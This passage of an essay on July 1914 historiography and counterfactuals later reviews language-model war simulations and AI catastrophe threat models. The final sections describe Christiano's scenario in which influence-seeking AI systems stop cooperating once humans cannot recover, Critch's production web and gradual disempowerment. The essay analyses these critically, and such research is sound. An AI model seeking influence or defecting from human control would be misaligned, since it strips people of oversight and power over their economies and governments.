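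Bernd Sösemann eventually got permission to compare the edition with the manuscripts, a mass of notebooks and loose sheets, and found extensive deletions that Erdmann had not mentioned. He mostly criticized Erdmann's workmanship, since he thought Erdmann had smoothed over a difficult source without distorting its content. The more serious problem is that the manuscript's original entries for the July Crisis have not survived, and the ones we have are a later reworking, as Sösemann (2016) explains in *Riezler, Kurt*. Brown (2015), in *Meine Liebe Käthe*, says Riezler himself had probably rewritten them.

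A diary is valuable because its writer doesn't yet know what will happen. Riezler knew when he rewrote these entries, so they are closer to a memoir. They cannot show how confident the chancellor was on 8 July in particular, and they are weak support for arguments that depend on exact wording. Copeland's case that Germany preferred war rests partly on the word "still" in the entry for that day, but Sösemann's English version of the sentence does not contain that word.

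The historian Fritz Stern remarked in 1967 that the most damaging thing about Riezler's notes for German policy was the absence of passages recording Bethmann Hollweg's efforts for peace. The inference from that absence holds up unusually well against the doubts about the diary, because someone editing it to protect the chancellor might have cut evidence of aggression but would hardly have cut evidence that he tried to prevent the war.

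Independent support also comes from Riezler's letters to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann, which the sociologist Günther Roth found in a Baltimore attic in 2009 while checking details for an edition of Max Weber's works. About a hundred of them were written from 17 August 1914, when Riezler went with the chancellor to military headquarters, and nobody had reworked them. In one he says that the war was not wanted but "still calculated", in Sösemann's translation. Brown's version has "precisely calculated", which sounds much more like a plan, but both say that the war was not wanted. In 1930 Riezler told Theodor Wolff, a newspaper editor, that Germany had played a risky game out of fear and had perhaps underestimated Russia's willingness to fight.

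The letters are biased too. In August 1914 Riezler expected a quick victory and was praising the chancellor's cleverness to the woman he hoped to marry. By 1930 he was making excuses, and a gamble that went wrong was a much milder charge than a planned war. But he gave roughly the same account both times, which makes it more credible.

All this still comes from Riezler, who before the crisis had published a book arguing that the great powers no longer dared to fight one another, so a government could win advantages by bluffing, though it might go too far and be unable to retreat. He may have seen his own theory in the chancellor's conduct. Afflerbach warns that readers of the diary often cannot tell whether Riezler is reporting Bethmann Hollweg's thoughts or his own. Wolff's diaries provide other evidence, because he talked privately with several leading men, including Bethmann Hollweg and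 Jagow, and his notes suggest a belief in their circle that Germany had caused the war by miscalculation. There is therefore still a good case that Germany took a calculated risk, despite the doubts about the July entries, but the evidence is too weak for a day-by-day account of the chancellor's intentions.

### Fischer's footnotes

Historians can draw opposite conclusions from the same document even when nobody disputes that it is authentic. In the exchange published by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg checks several of the documents behind Fischer's argument, and Schuker defends Fischer's readings as reasonable and usually convincing.

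One of those documents is Jagow's letter of 18 July to Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London. Jagow wrote that Russia was not ready to fight but would be in a few years, and that Slavic feeling was growing more hostile to Germany. Fischer took him to mean that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that this was the best time for it. Trachtenberg replies that Jagow mentions no such struggle in the letter. He thinks Jagow's point was that an unprepared Russia would stay out, so the war could be confined to Serbia.

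Russian unreadiness supports both conclusions. It made Russia more likely to give way, and it made war less dangerous if Russia did not. Jagow was also writing to an ambassador who disliked the policy, so he had reason to present it as safe. The letter therefore doesn't show which reading is correct. But Trachtenberg is right about the paraphrase, because Fischer added the sentence that would have settled the matter.

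A second example is harder to defend. Fischer quoted Bethmann Hollweg as telling the Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia did not want war and that Austria had forced it to mobilize. If the chancellor believed that, he had no good reason to answer Russia's general mobilization with war. But he was summarizing what Sazonov had told the German ambassador the day before, and he went on to dispute it. He was also talking about Russia's partial mobilization, since Berlin did not learn of the general one until the next morning. Volker Berghahn repeated Fischer's version in 1973, and Niall Ferguson later relied on Berghahn, so a reader could mistake the three books for independent sources.

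Schuker stresses the difficult conditions in which Fischer worked, and some mistakes are to be expected from anyone who reads so many files. Trachtenberg objects that these mistakes all favor the same side. They weaken Fischer's claim that Germany wanted a European war from the start. However, the evidence for the blank check and for Germany's refusal to restrain Austria-Hungary for most of July does not depend on his paraphrases.

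### One archive or several

Some historians blame the country whose archives they know best, but others do not. Fischer worked mainly on Germany and blamed Germany, and McMeekin worked on Russia and blamed Russia. Zara Steiner, John Keiger and Dominic Lieven studied Britain, France and Russia in depth, yet the prevailing view, as Mulligan describes it, remained that these powers had reacted defensively to Germany. Konrad Canis, in a 2011 study of German policy, blames Russia as well as Germany, and attributes a desire for conquest to Russia but only a desire for security to Germany.

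Relying on a single government's archive can probably mislead a historian in two ways. The archive makes that government look like the one that made the decisions, because foreign governments appear mostly as events it responds to. But the archive is also full of its leaders' fears, and a historian who reads enough of their reports about a menacing neighbour may come to share those fears. Which effect is stronger will depend on the question the historian set out to answer.

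Mombauer reports that all the most recent contributions consider every major government, and that explanations centred on one of them have fallen out of favour. McMeekin himself took a more comparative approach in his second book on the war's origins. Comparison corrects the first error, because the Russian files show the reasons for a move that looks unprovoked from Berlin. But a book with a chapter for each capital will describe risk-taking in every chapter, and readers may assume that equal space means equal responsibility. Historians who compare the governments still have to work out whose risk made the others' risks necessary.

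### Counting hostility at Stanford

In the 1960s a Stanford University group led by the political scientist Robert North, which included Ole Holsti and Richard Brody, tried to avoid relying on historians' judgement by counting statements in messages written by the leaders of the five main powers between late June and 4 August 1914. Coders broke the texts into single statements and recorded who was perceiving, whom they perceived, what action or attitude they described and at whom it was directed. They then rated the intensity of what each statement expressed, for instance hostility. The group sorted the more than 5,000 statements into twelve periods, which covered days or weeks early in the crisis and often a single day towards the end, when far more messages were sent.

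In an early study, Dina Zinnes, North and Howard Koch asked whether leaders would hold back if they thought their state was weaker than its enemies. In 1914 the belief that they were weaker did not deter leaders, and the group concluded that a strong enough sense of threat or injury outweighs an awareness of weakness. In later work, researchers found that leaders felt most wronged when they were making their gravest decisions. Holsti reported in 1965 that, as stress rose, leaders saw their own alternatives narrowing but thought their enemies still had a choice. The group also compared perceptions with military moves, and found that Germany and Austria-Hungary overreacted to the other side's actions.

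Holsti's finding is directly relevant to the dispute over drift. If every government thought that only its opponents could still stop, each would wait for the others, and a general war could follow without anyone preferring it. The finding also quantifies an impression that many readers of the documents have had.

A coder can count only what leaders wrote, and they often wrote to persuade. A minister who had a choice and wanted to hide it might well write "We have no choice." The coding also cannot show whether a perception was mistaken. A Russian minister who described Germany as hostile on 31 July was right, so his statement is not evidence of a misunderstanding. The texts came from the published editions, so the coding shares their omissions. The 5,000 statements also come from a single crisis, so they cannot show that leaders felt more hostility in 1914 than in a crisis that ended peacefully.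 The Stanford group recognized the need for a comparison and applied similar methods to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The more recent *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these problems. It used human coders and a language model to record who did what to whom in 475 international crises since 1918, then estimated whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen a crisis. It tested two older ideas, that threats provoke counter-threats in a spiral and that failing to make credible threats invites aggression. The results supported neither in its classic form. The same move can calm one crisis and worsen the next, and the paper gives the series of crises before 1914 as the most obvious example. The data start too late to include the First World War, but the result is a reason not to infer a general law of escalation from the Stanford counts.

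### Hindsight and war guilt

Everyone who studies July 1914 knows how it ended, and this affects how they judge what the leaders knew. Jervis points out that we blame optimistic leaders for misjudging the danger and pessimistic ones for going ahead when they saw it coming, so nearly any state of mind can count against them. He also notes that nobody agonizes over responsibility for the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, partly because it ended in a quick victory. If the war of 1914 had ended by Christmas, historians would probably have read the leaders' telegrams with much less suspicion.

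Later events also changed the questions historians asked. After 1945, they looked in the German Empire for the origins of Hitler, and Mulligan describes studies of the Empire by younger West Germans as a proxy for confronting the Nazi past. After the Cold War ended peacefully, historians began to ask how the great powers had avoided fighting one another for four decades before 1914. Historians who ask this look at diplomacy that worked, which makes the war seem more like an accident. In 1972 Imanuel Geiss, one of Fischer's main followers, wrote that Germany's predominant part in causing the war was "no longer debated and no longer deniable". In 2014 the historian R. J. W. Evans called the Fischer thesis "almost dead". New sources had appeared in those forty years, but not enough to explain so large a change.

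Historians on each side tend to explain the other side's success politically. John Röhl, who largely accepts Fischer's view, has attributed the German enthusiasm for Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* to a longing for a national past free of guilt. That may well explain the book's sales, but it does not show that Clark is wrong, just as the German Foreign Office's funding of sympathetic historians in the 1920s did not make Russia's mobilization any less important.

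### Why an archive favours decisions

The surviving records also have a bias that no editor intended, because decisions usually leave more papers than drift does. This is an inference from how such records come about, and historians have not tested it. When people make a decision, someone drafts, signs and files an order, and if colleagues objected there may be minutes, as there are for the Austro-Hungarian ministers' meeting on 7 July. Diplomats came to expect that every crisis would end in a settlement, but this happened gradually rather than at a meeting, and a proposal that nobody thought of making leaves no record. A historian who reads what survives will therefore see many people making choices, and is likely to give those choices too much weight.

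Other things can offset this bias. People burn papers that incriminate them, which removes evidence of decisions in particular. The great editions of the 1920s drew on archives but still encouraged belief in drift, because they reached so far back. These effects came from destroying and selecting documents, and I think an archive that clerks had kept complete would still be biased towards decision.

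A historian can partly correct for this by using records that were not about policy. The army's lists of soldiers on harvest leave explain part of Vienna's delay better than any minister's letter, and Trumpener used routine intelligence reports to show what the German generals were reacting to. It also helps to ask, before opening a file, what evidence drift would have left in it. The Tsar's decree of 30 July would be there whether the war began by drift or by decision. It proves that he ordered general mobilization, which nobody disputes, but it does not show how far two earlier retreats and the fear of a German army that could mobilize faster had already narrowed the choices he thought he had.

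## Would one different choice have prevented the war?

If the Tsar's order of 30 July was a decision, the war would not have come as it did without it. No document can prove this, because it is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Historians often make such claims implicitly. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, point out that anyone who calls the Sarajevo murders a spark, or the summer of 1914 a window of opportunity, implies that there would have been no war without them. They distinguish a strict form of the claim, in which war could not have happened otherwise, from a looser one, in which it would have been very unlikely.

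### What makes a counterfactual credible

In an American Historical Association essay (2015), Yoav Tenembaum, who teaches diplomacy, separates counterfactual history from science fiction. We can sensibly ask what would have happened if Gavrilo Princip had missed, but asking what would have happened if a meteorite had hit him first is science fiction, because nothing in the situation suggested that this might happen.

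The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, in a chapter of the volume edited by Goertz and Levy, calls an acceptable change a "minimal rewrite". His example is the archduke's car in Sarajevo. Royal processions nearly always keep to the planned route, so the driver avoiding the wrong turning would be, if anything, more ordinary than what happened.

The historian Paul Schroeder, writing in the same volume, doubts that small changes are enough. He argues that a major change, such as Napoleon dying in the war of 1798 to 1801, would alter so much that nobody could work out what Europe would have looked like. But a minor change may alter nothing important. Schroeder thinks the war would have ended much the same way if Napoleon had lost the battle of Marengo in 1800, as he nearly did. He would rather begin with the alternatives that people at the time were weighing, and then add any they failed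 to see.

Together, these suggestions imply that a credible counterfactual about July 1914 changes something small and specifies what the actor does instead, preferably something the actor had done before or nearly did. It leaves the other governments with the aims and fears they had. It follows the consequences for only a few steps, because each step adds a guess. The result is still uncertain, but so is any ordinary causal claim. Lebow (2011) argues in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions and on the logic that connects them.

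### Three choices that could have gone differently

We have unusually good evidence about what would have happened if Bethmann Hollweg had answered Vienna on 6 July 1914 as he had in February 1913, by advising against force. Berchtold would have lost both Franz Joseph's consent and his best argument against Tisza. Jack Levy, in his chapter of Goertz and Levy, says that Berchtold and Conrad both preferred a negotiated settlement to fighting Russia and Serbia without Germany. Albertini thought that neither they nor the emperor would have gone ahead if Germany had not wanted it. Levy therefore considers German support necessary for any war in 1914, though he allows that Austria-Hungary might have managed a limited punitive strike alone.

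It is harder to explain why Berlin would have refused after the murders. The Kaiser considered Franz Ferdinand a friend and had seen him only two weeks before his death. Lebow suspects that the murders finally made Bethmann Hollweg willing to risk war. In a more modest change, Germany would have promised to support Tisza's plan to make hard demands that Serbia could meet. This would have required a smaller shift in Berlin's thinking, but war could more easily have followed if Serbia had refused.

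Nicholas II had already cancelled general mobilization once, on 29 July, so it is easy to imagine him refusing it again the next afternoon. It is much less clear what that would have achieved. The Kaiser would have received King George's proposal that night with no Russian decree in force, and Moltke would have had no general mobilization to report in the morning. However, Berchtold was still refusing to compromise, and German military intelligence was passing on premature and exaggerated reports of Russian activity. If Copeland and Schuker are right that Berlin was going ahead anyway, a Russian delay would have deprived the German leaders of an excuse without necessarily stopping them.

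Delaying mobilization is also very different from never mobilizing. Levy ranks the possible outcomes by each government's preferences, and he places a local war in which Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia last for Russia, below even a European war. A Tsar who never mobilized would have accepted the outcome his government liked least. The credible alternative is therefore a delay of a few days, which would have helped only if someone had used the time to propose terms. There may have been a better opportunity a week earlier. Levy argues that Sazonov pushed for mobilization only because he believed a partial one, against Austria-Hungary alone, would not lead to a general war. If someone had persuaded him on 24 July that it might, he would have had a strong reason to wait.

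An early British warning would have shown German leaders that they risked the outcome they feared most. According to Levy, they preferred a local war to a continental war against France and Russia, and a continental war to a negotiated peace, but ranked a world war involving Britain last. He concludes that Germany would not have backed an attack on Serbia, or risked war with Russia, without assuming that Britain would stay neutral at first. A warning could therefore have worked even if Copeland is right that Germany's leaders were ready to fight a continental war.

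Grey could not give a believable early warning, however, because most of the cabinet opposed fighting. Levy adds that much of Parliament and the financial community also wanted neutrality, and that the financiers feared a war would damage a very large trade with Germany. To make an early warning believable, we would have to change the views of half the cabinet as well as Grey's choice, which is no longer a minimal rewrite of history.

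An earlier British warning is not an encouraging precedent. Britain warned Germany in December 1912, after Bethmann Hollweg told parliament that Germany would fight if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. As Trachtenberg recounts in Jervis and colleagues, the warning provoked the Kaiser into calling the meeting at which Moltke asked for war. No war followed, so the warning may have done some good. But nineteen months later Germany's civilian leaders were again counting on British neutrality, while many of the generals expected Britain to fight and were willing to go to war anyway.

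Refusing the blank check is therefore the best candidate for a single choice that would have prevented war that summer. Few steps separated it from the war, and the chancellor who confirmed the check had advised the opposite the year before.

### Would the peace have lasted?

Lebow thinks a refusal in Berlin would probably have done more than postpone the war. He traces the war to three largely separate developments that came to a head at almost the same time. Germany feared that it would soon be unable to defeat France and Russia one after the other. Austria-Hungary felt threatened by Serbia's gains in the Balkan Wars. Russia's rulers, after several humiliations abroad and a revolution at home, had resolved not to back down again. He compares the war to a house fire that needed a lighted candle on a window sill, a draught, a curtain and a smoke alarm with a dead battery. He argues that if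 the Austrian and German changes of mind had been as little as two years apart, Austria-Hungary would not have been so intent on destroying Serbia, or Germany so willing to encourage it.

The murders were also unusually well suited to starting a war. They outraged two emperors and let Bethmann Hollweg present Russia as the aggressor, and the Social Democrats would not have supported a war otherwise. They removed the strongest opponent of war in Vienna, Franz Ferdinand, who was convinced that an attack on Serbia would bring in Russia. Lebow borrows a counterfactual from Samuel Williamson in which the assassin kills Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, who favoured war, and the archduke survives. Franz Ferdinand and Tisza disliked each other and rarely agreed, so Franz Joseph would probably have listened if both had advised restraint.

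On Lebow's account, this window would have closed by 1917. Russia's new railways and larger army would have made it impossible for Germany to defeat France first, so its generals would have had to adopt a defensive plan. German leaders might then have discovered that their neighbours were in no hurry to attack.

Levy finds most of this compelling but draws the opposite conclusion. He says Moltke would have agreed about 1917 and would therefore have made sure that Germany fought before then. Princip reportedly made a similar argument in prison, though he had an obvious personal reason to believe it. Asked how he felt about so many deaths, he replied that Germany would have found another excuse.

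Levy shows that the generals had a motive, but they also needed an opportunity and the civilians' consent. They had asked for war in 1905 and 1912, and the chancellors had refused both times. Lebow quotes McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, who wanted a reason to bomb North Vietnam in 1965 and said that Vietcong attacks were like streetcars, because if he missed one there would soon be another. Crises in which Austria-Hungary was certain to fight, Russia looked like the aggressor and Britain seemed likely to stay out were rarer. Still, the pressure on the German civilians would have grown as 1917 approached, so a crisis in 1915 or 1916 could have been more dangerous than the one in 1912. After that the danger would have fallen, if Lebow is right about the German army's options.

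Schroeder goes further than Levy. He argues that the absence of a general war among the great powers since 1815 must have had causes, and that by 1914 the people who would have had to maintain the peace found the necessary steps unthinkable. Jervis, in his introduction to the exchange in Jervis and colleagues, says part of this argument is that Russia was pressing forward in the Balkans, a region vital to Austria-Hungary, while Britain stood aside as relations among the powers changed in ways that put Austria-Hungary's future at risk.

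Schroeder accepts that the Sarajevo murders were full of chance and that the leaders considered other courses. He compares them to someone driving an old car with faulty brakes down a mountain road. No particular bend has to cause the crash, but if the driver ignores the danger, at some point a crash becomes inevitable. Schroeder (2025) argues in *Prudence vs Recklessness* that historians disagree much more about what lay behind the crisis than about who started it. A Times Higher Education reviewer of Lebow's later book on the subject, *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, similarly objects that chance governs the fate of an archduke much more than it governs a continent's rush into war.

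It is hard to know which steps had become unthinkable by July 1914. Grey could still conceive of a conference. Schroeder could reply that a conference needs more than one government to consider it, and Berchtold had given up on such methods. But Bethmann Hollweg's advice in 1913 had also preserved the peace, and it is hard to believe that he could no longer imagine giving such advice seventeen months later. Schroeder is more persuasive about the long run, since Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia would have outlived any settlement.

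Afflerbach takes the same decades of peace as evidence that war was unlikely. *An Improbable War?*, his 2007 collection with the historian David Stevenson, covers the subject and includes a chapter by Schroeder. Afflerbach explains the war by saying that success in earlier crises had made the leaders careless, but we can't tell from this what would have happened after one more success. A narrow escape in 1914 might have frightened them into taking more care, or might equally have persuaded them that crises always end well.

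### A model of one refusal

A simple model can clarify what these writers disagree about. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a war starts only if five actors all escalate, and each escalates with a probability of 0.8, whatever the others do. The probability of war is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. If each actor's probability of escalating is 0.5, the probability of war falls to about 0.03. If one of the five is certain to refuse, it is zero.

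Suppose instead that any one of ten actors can cause a disaster alone, and each has a 0.05 probability of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.60, so the risk of disaster is 0.40. Removing one actor lowers the risk to 0.37.

| Invented case | Risk if the actors are independent | Risk if they all act alike |
|---|---|---|
| All five must escalate, 0.8 each | 0.33 | 0.80 |
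| All five must escalate, 0.5 each | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| All five must escalate, one certain to refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Any one of ten is enough, 0.05 each | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Any one of nine is enough, 0.05 each | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Background conditions, such as alliances, war plans and memories of earlier retreats, set the probability of each step. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the risk of war by ten. But each step still depends on a choice, and even at 0.8 a single refusal prevents the war. A historian who stresses conditions and one who stresses choices may therefore both be describing the same crisis correctly.

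In terms of the model, Lebow and his critics also disagree about how risky later crises would have been. Suppose one refusal ends the crisis of 1914 peacefully, and three similar crises follow. If each still carries a 0.33 risk of war, the chance of at least one war is about 0.70, and the refusal has mostly delayed war. If conditions have improved and each carries a risk of 0.03, the chance is only about 0.09. Levy and Schroeder expect something closer to the higher risk. Lebow expects the lower one, at least once the German generals had given up their plan to defeat France first.

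With five actors, a minister who refuses to escalate and stays in office brings the risk to zero. If the minister resigns instead, and the successor escalates with a probability of 0.8, the risk stays at 0.33. With ten actors, removing one lowers the risk by only three percentage points, even if nobody takes the vacant place. Yet when a disaster does happen in that version, exactly one actor has caused it nearly four times out of five. An investigator could then truthfully say that it would not have happened without that person.

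When all five actors must escalate, the risk of war is higher if they tend to escalate or hold back together, because the others are then less likely to stop what one begins. Suppose half of all crises are tense and half are calm, and each actor is 0.95 likely to escalate in the tense ones and 0.65 likely in the calm ones. Each actor's average probability of escalating is still 0.8, but the risk of war rises from 0.33 to 0.44. When any one of ten actors is enough, this correlation lowers the risk, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong.

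July 1914 looks most like the version with five actors, because a European war required several governments to go ahead. Their decisions affected one another. Germany's promise of support made Austria-Hungary's attack much more likely, and Russia's mobilization did the same for Germany's. One government's refusal could also have made others more likely to refuse, so an early refusal would probably have done more to prevent the war than a late one.

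### Two simulations

Historians cannot rerun July 1914, but researchers have run imaginary crises with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of governments. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt, now mainly of historical interest. Copies of a language model played eight countries, each with a profile of its leadership, forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. In each round a country could mobilize, declare war, propose alliances or treaties, send messages or wait. The researchers replaced most of the names to discourage the model from simply recalling history, so Britain became Country B and the archduke became a murdered king.

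Hua and colleagues simulated the crisis with OpenAI's GPT-4. With the Sarajevo murder as the trigger, a general war broke out in all seven runs, though Britain fought Germany in only one. They then changed or removed the trigger and ran each version three times. Without a trigger, every country mobilized but none declared war. A naval incident between Britain and Germany that killed ten people led to war in one run, and a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Straits led to war in two.

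The results do not support the researchers' conclusion that a major war was "bound to occur eventually" because small incidents are inevitable. The version without a trigger produced no war, though it was run only three times. If the chance of war had been one half, three peaceful runs in a row would still have occurred one time in eight. The outcome also depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the countries to be cautious, none declared war in ten rounds, and when they encouraged aggression, war began in the first round.

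Their check for memorization is not very reassuring either. They trained an older model, GPT-3.5, on 108 examples from an invented history in which the war never happened, and it still produced a war. But GPT-3.5's declarations of war were already close to random before this training, so the result is little help in judging whether GPT-4 was remembering 1914.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how models behave in a nuclear crisis. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had thirty options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline within the story.

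GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The same model escalated far more when its circumstances changed, much as the invented probabilities above rise with background conditions. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a rule that simulates accidents raised a lesser choice to the maximum. None of the three models ever chose a concession.

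Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines came with different stories. In one game with a deadline, the instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they said that defeat would end the regime. The scoring also gave territory to the side that escalated further, so a model that never backed down may only have been trying to win under those rules.

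Neither simulation is evidence about the statesmen of 1914. Payne did not set out to reproduce that crisis. Hua and colleagues did, but they gave each country a single agent, so their simulation could not show Tisza resisting Berchtold or Moltke working against his chancellor. By their own account, they also left out communication delays and the differences in mobilization speed that frightened the German generals. The models did not stand to lose a throne or a son, as leaders in 1914 did. They had also learned from a great deal of writing by people who knew how July 1914 ended, so a run that ends in war may only reflect what those people believed.

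## Which accounts of AI catastrophe rest on drift, and how well do they hold up?

In the simulated crises, the danger grew when a model playing a national leader chose to escalate. In several widely read accounts of AI catastrophe, people lose control of their economies and governments without any such choice. This happens over years or decades, through purchases, appointments and laws that mostly look sensible at the time, and no person or machine has to aim for it.

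### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the idea an influential early form in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is most useful for goals that people can measure. A police force that wants less crime measures reported crime, which it can lower by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints. Christiano expects AI to become very good at improving such measures without achieving the goals behind them, for companies and legislatures as well as the police. People would correct the measures until the system became too complex for them to follow, an ending Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". In a second ending, "with a bang", AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. Because these systems act on purpose, this ending is harder to class as drift.

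Andrew Critch, who later wrote *TASRA* with Stuart Russell, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes processes that tend to reach the same end whichever actors carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

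In Critch's main AI example, the "production web", companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that automate most can make deals fastest. These companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form an economy that needs no people. In a second version, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends with the companies using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

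This is the most extreme form of replaceability. If Critch is right, removing one company changes who does the damage but does not prevent it. However, the three versions end alike because Critch wrote them that way. They show what such a process would look like, but not whether competition among AI companies is one. Political scientists can count how often military preparations have ended in pre-emptive war, but there is no record of economies without workers. Critch does not claim that individual actors are irrelevant, and compares the two kinds of explanation to the chemistry and biology of the human body.

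### How gradual disempowerment would work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turned these stories into a general argument. It starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on them. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. Labour has received about 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies therefore have to attract workers and please customers, whatever their owners care about.

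States depend on people too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. In culture, a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes on the argument, praises the point about culture in particular, because this limit on harmful beliefs would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete.

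The second part of the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI may be able to do those other tasks too. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision would then lose to one that doesn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, so AI would replace human workers sooner.

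The state would get its taxes from AI profits, so it would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments can buy the loyalty of the powerful and neglect everyone else. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders and might detect a protest before it began.

They give a small cultural example that has already happened. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could soon imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily, and ideas that spread this way need not be good for people.

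In the third part, losses in one area cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people. At first, people might lose influence while growing richer. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

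The first step is plausible but incomplete. Pensioners do little paid work and serve in no army, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people won the vote when states needed them, and might lose it once states no longer do. The comparison with oil states suggests that the order of events matters. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and has remained one while earning a great deal from it. Many countries would likewise have elections and courts in place before advanced AI arrives, so their citizens would be better placed than people whose rulers had oil money first.

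It is also unclear how far the argument depends on AI systems disobeying their owners. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would still lose control by default, because they would keep handing over power voluntarily. But owners of obedient AI systems could tell those systems to look after them. One answer is that the wealth of owners who spend on themselves will grow more slowly than that of owners who reinvest everything. Another is that wealth does not guarantee power when an economy changes fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power during the industrial revolution, but it lost that power to entrepreneurs, who were also people. If AI is obedient, the argument gives good reason to fear that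 most people will lose their influence, but much less reason to think that everyone will.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that may go on working while people lose their place in it, whereas Kasirzadeh describes one that breaks down. Her decisive and accumulative types also differ in how the damage spreads. In the decisive type, a superintelligence reaches every part of society and grows more capable as it gains resources, with nothing to counterbalance it. In the accumulative type, many AI systems each disrupt a few sectors, and the disruptions worsen one another until one more shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

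She illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts, and criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors.

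Then a cyberattack hits the power grids. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven trading had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them too deeply to cooperate. AI errors that used to be minor spread through hospitals and communication networks, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

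Each step in this scenario is believable, but the trigger does not fit drift well, because somebody planned the attack, and without it the collapse would not have happened as it did. Kasirzadeh could reply that a society this fragile would have collapsed at the next shock instead. Whether that is right depends on how often such shocks occur and whether society would have recovered between them, which the scenario doesn't specify. Levy and Lebow disagree about much the same thing for 1914.

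Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that a collapse could be irreversible, since the economies it disrupted started working again.

### Who would have to approve it?

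In one chain of events in *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI takes over most paid work, and the state responds by taxing the profits to support people who have lost their wages. Because the state no longer relies on its citizens' taxes, it no longer has to keep them productive and cooperative, while they now depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as an interaction between economy and state, without listing the people who would have to agree. The table below lists those people and adds two later steps from the same account.

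| Step | Who must approve, fund or permit it | Would another have done the same in their place? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace staff with AI | Managers, boards and investors; the developer who sells the AI; lawmakers who allow it | Yes for most firms and developers, since a rival would |
| The state taxes AI profits in place of wages | Legislature, finance ministry | No other body could, though any government short of revenue would want to |
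| The state pays most people's income | Legislature, and the voters who elect it | As above |
| The state needs its citizens less | Nobody | Does not apply |
| The state automates its offices, police and army | Head of government, legislature, procurement officials, courts that could object | A successor might, but no outside body could |
| The state ignores voters or cuts back their rights | Government, legislature, courts, and whoever carries out the orders | A successor might, but no outside body could |

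The fourth step is pure drift, since nobody votes to make citizens less necessary. The first comes close, because if a manager refuses, a competitor will probably go ahead. The last two are less like drift, because a country can keep its human police officers even if its rivals automate theirs.

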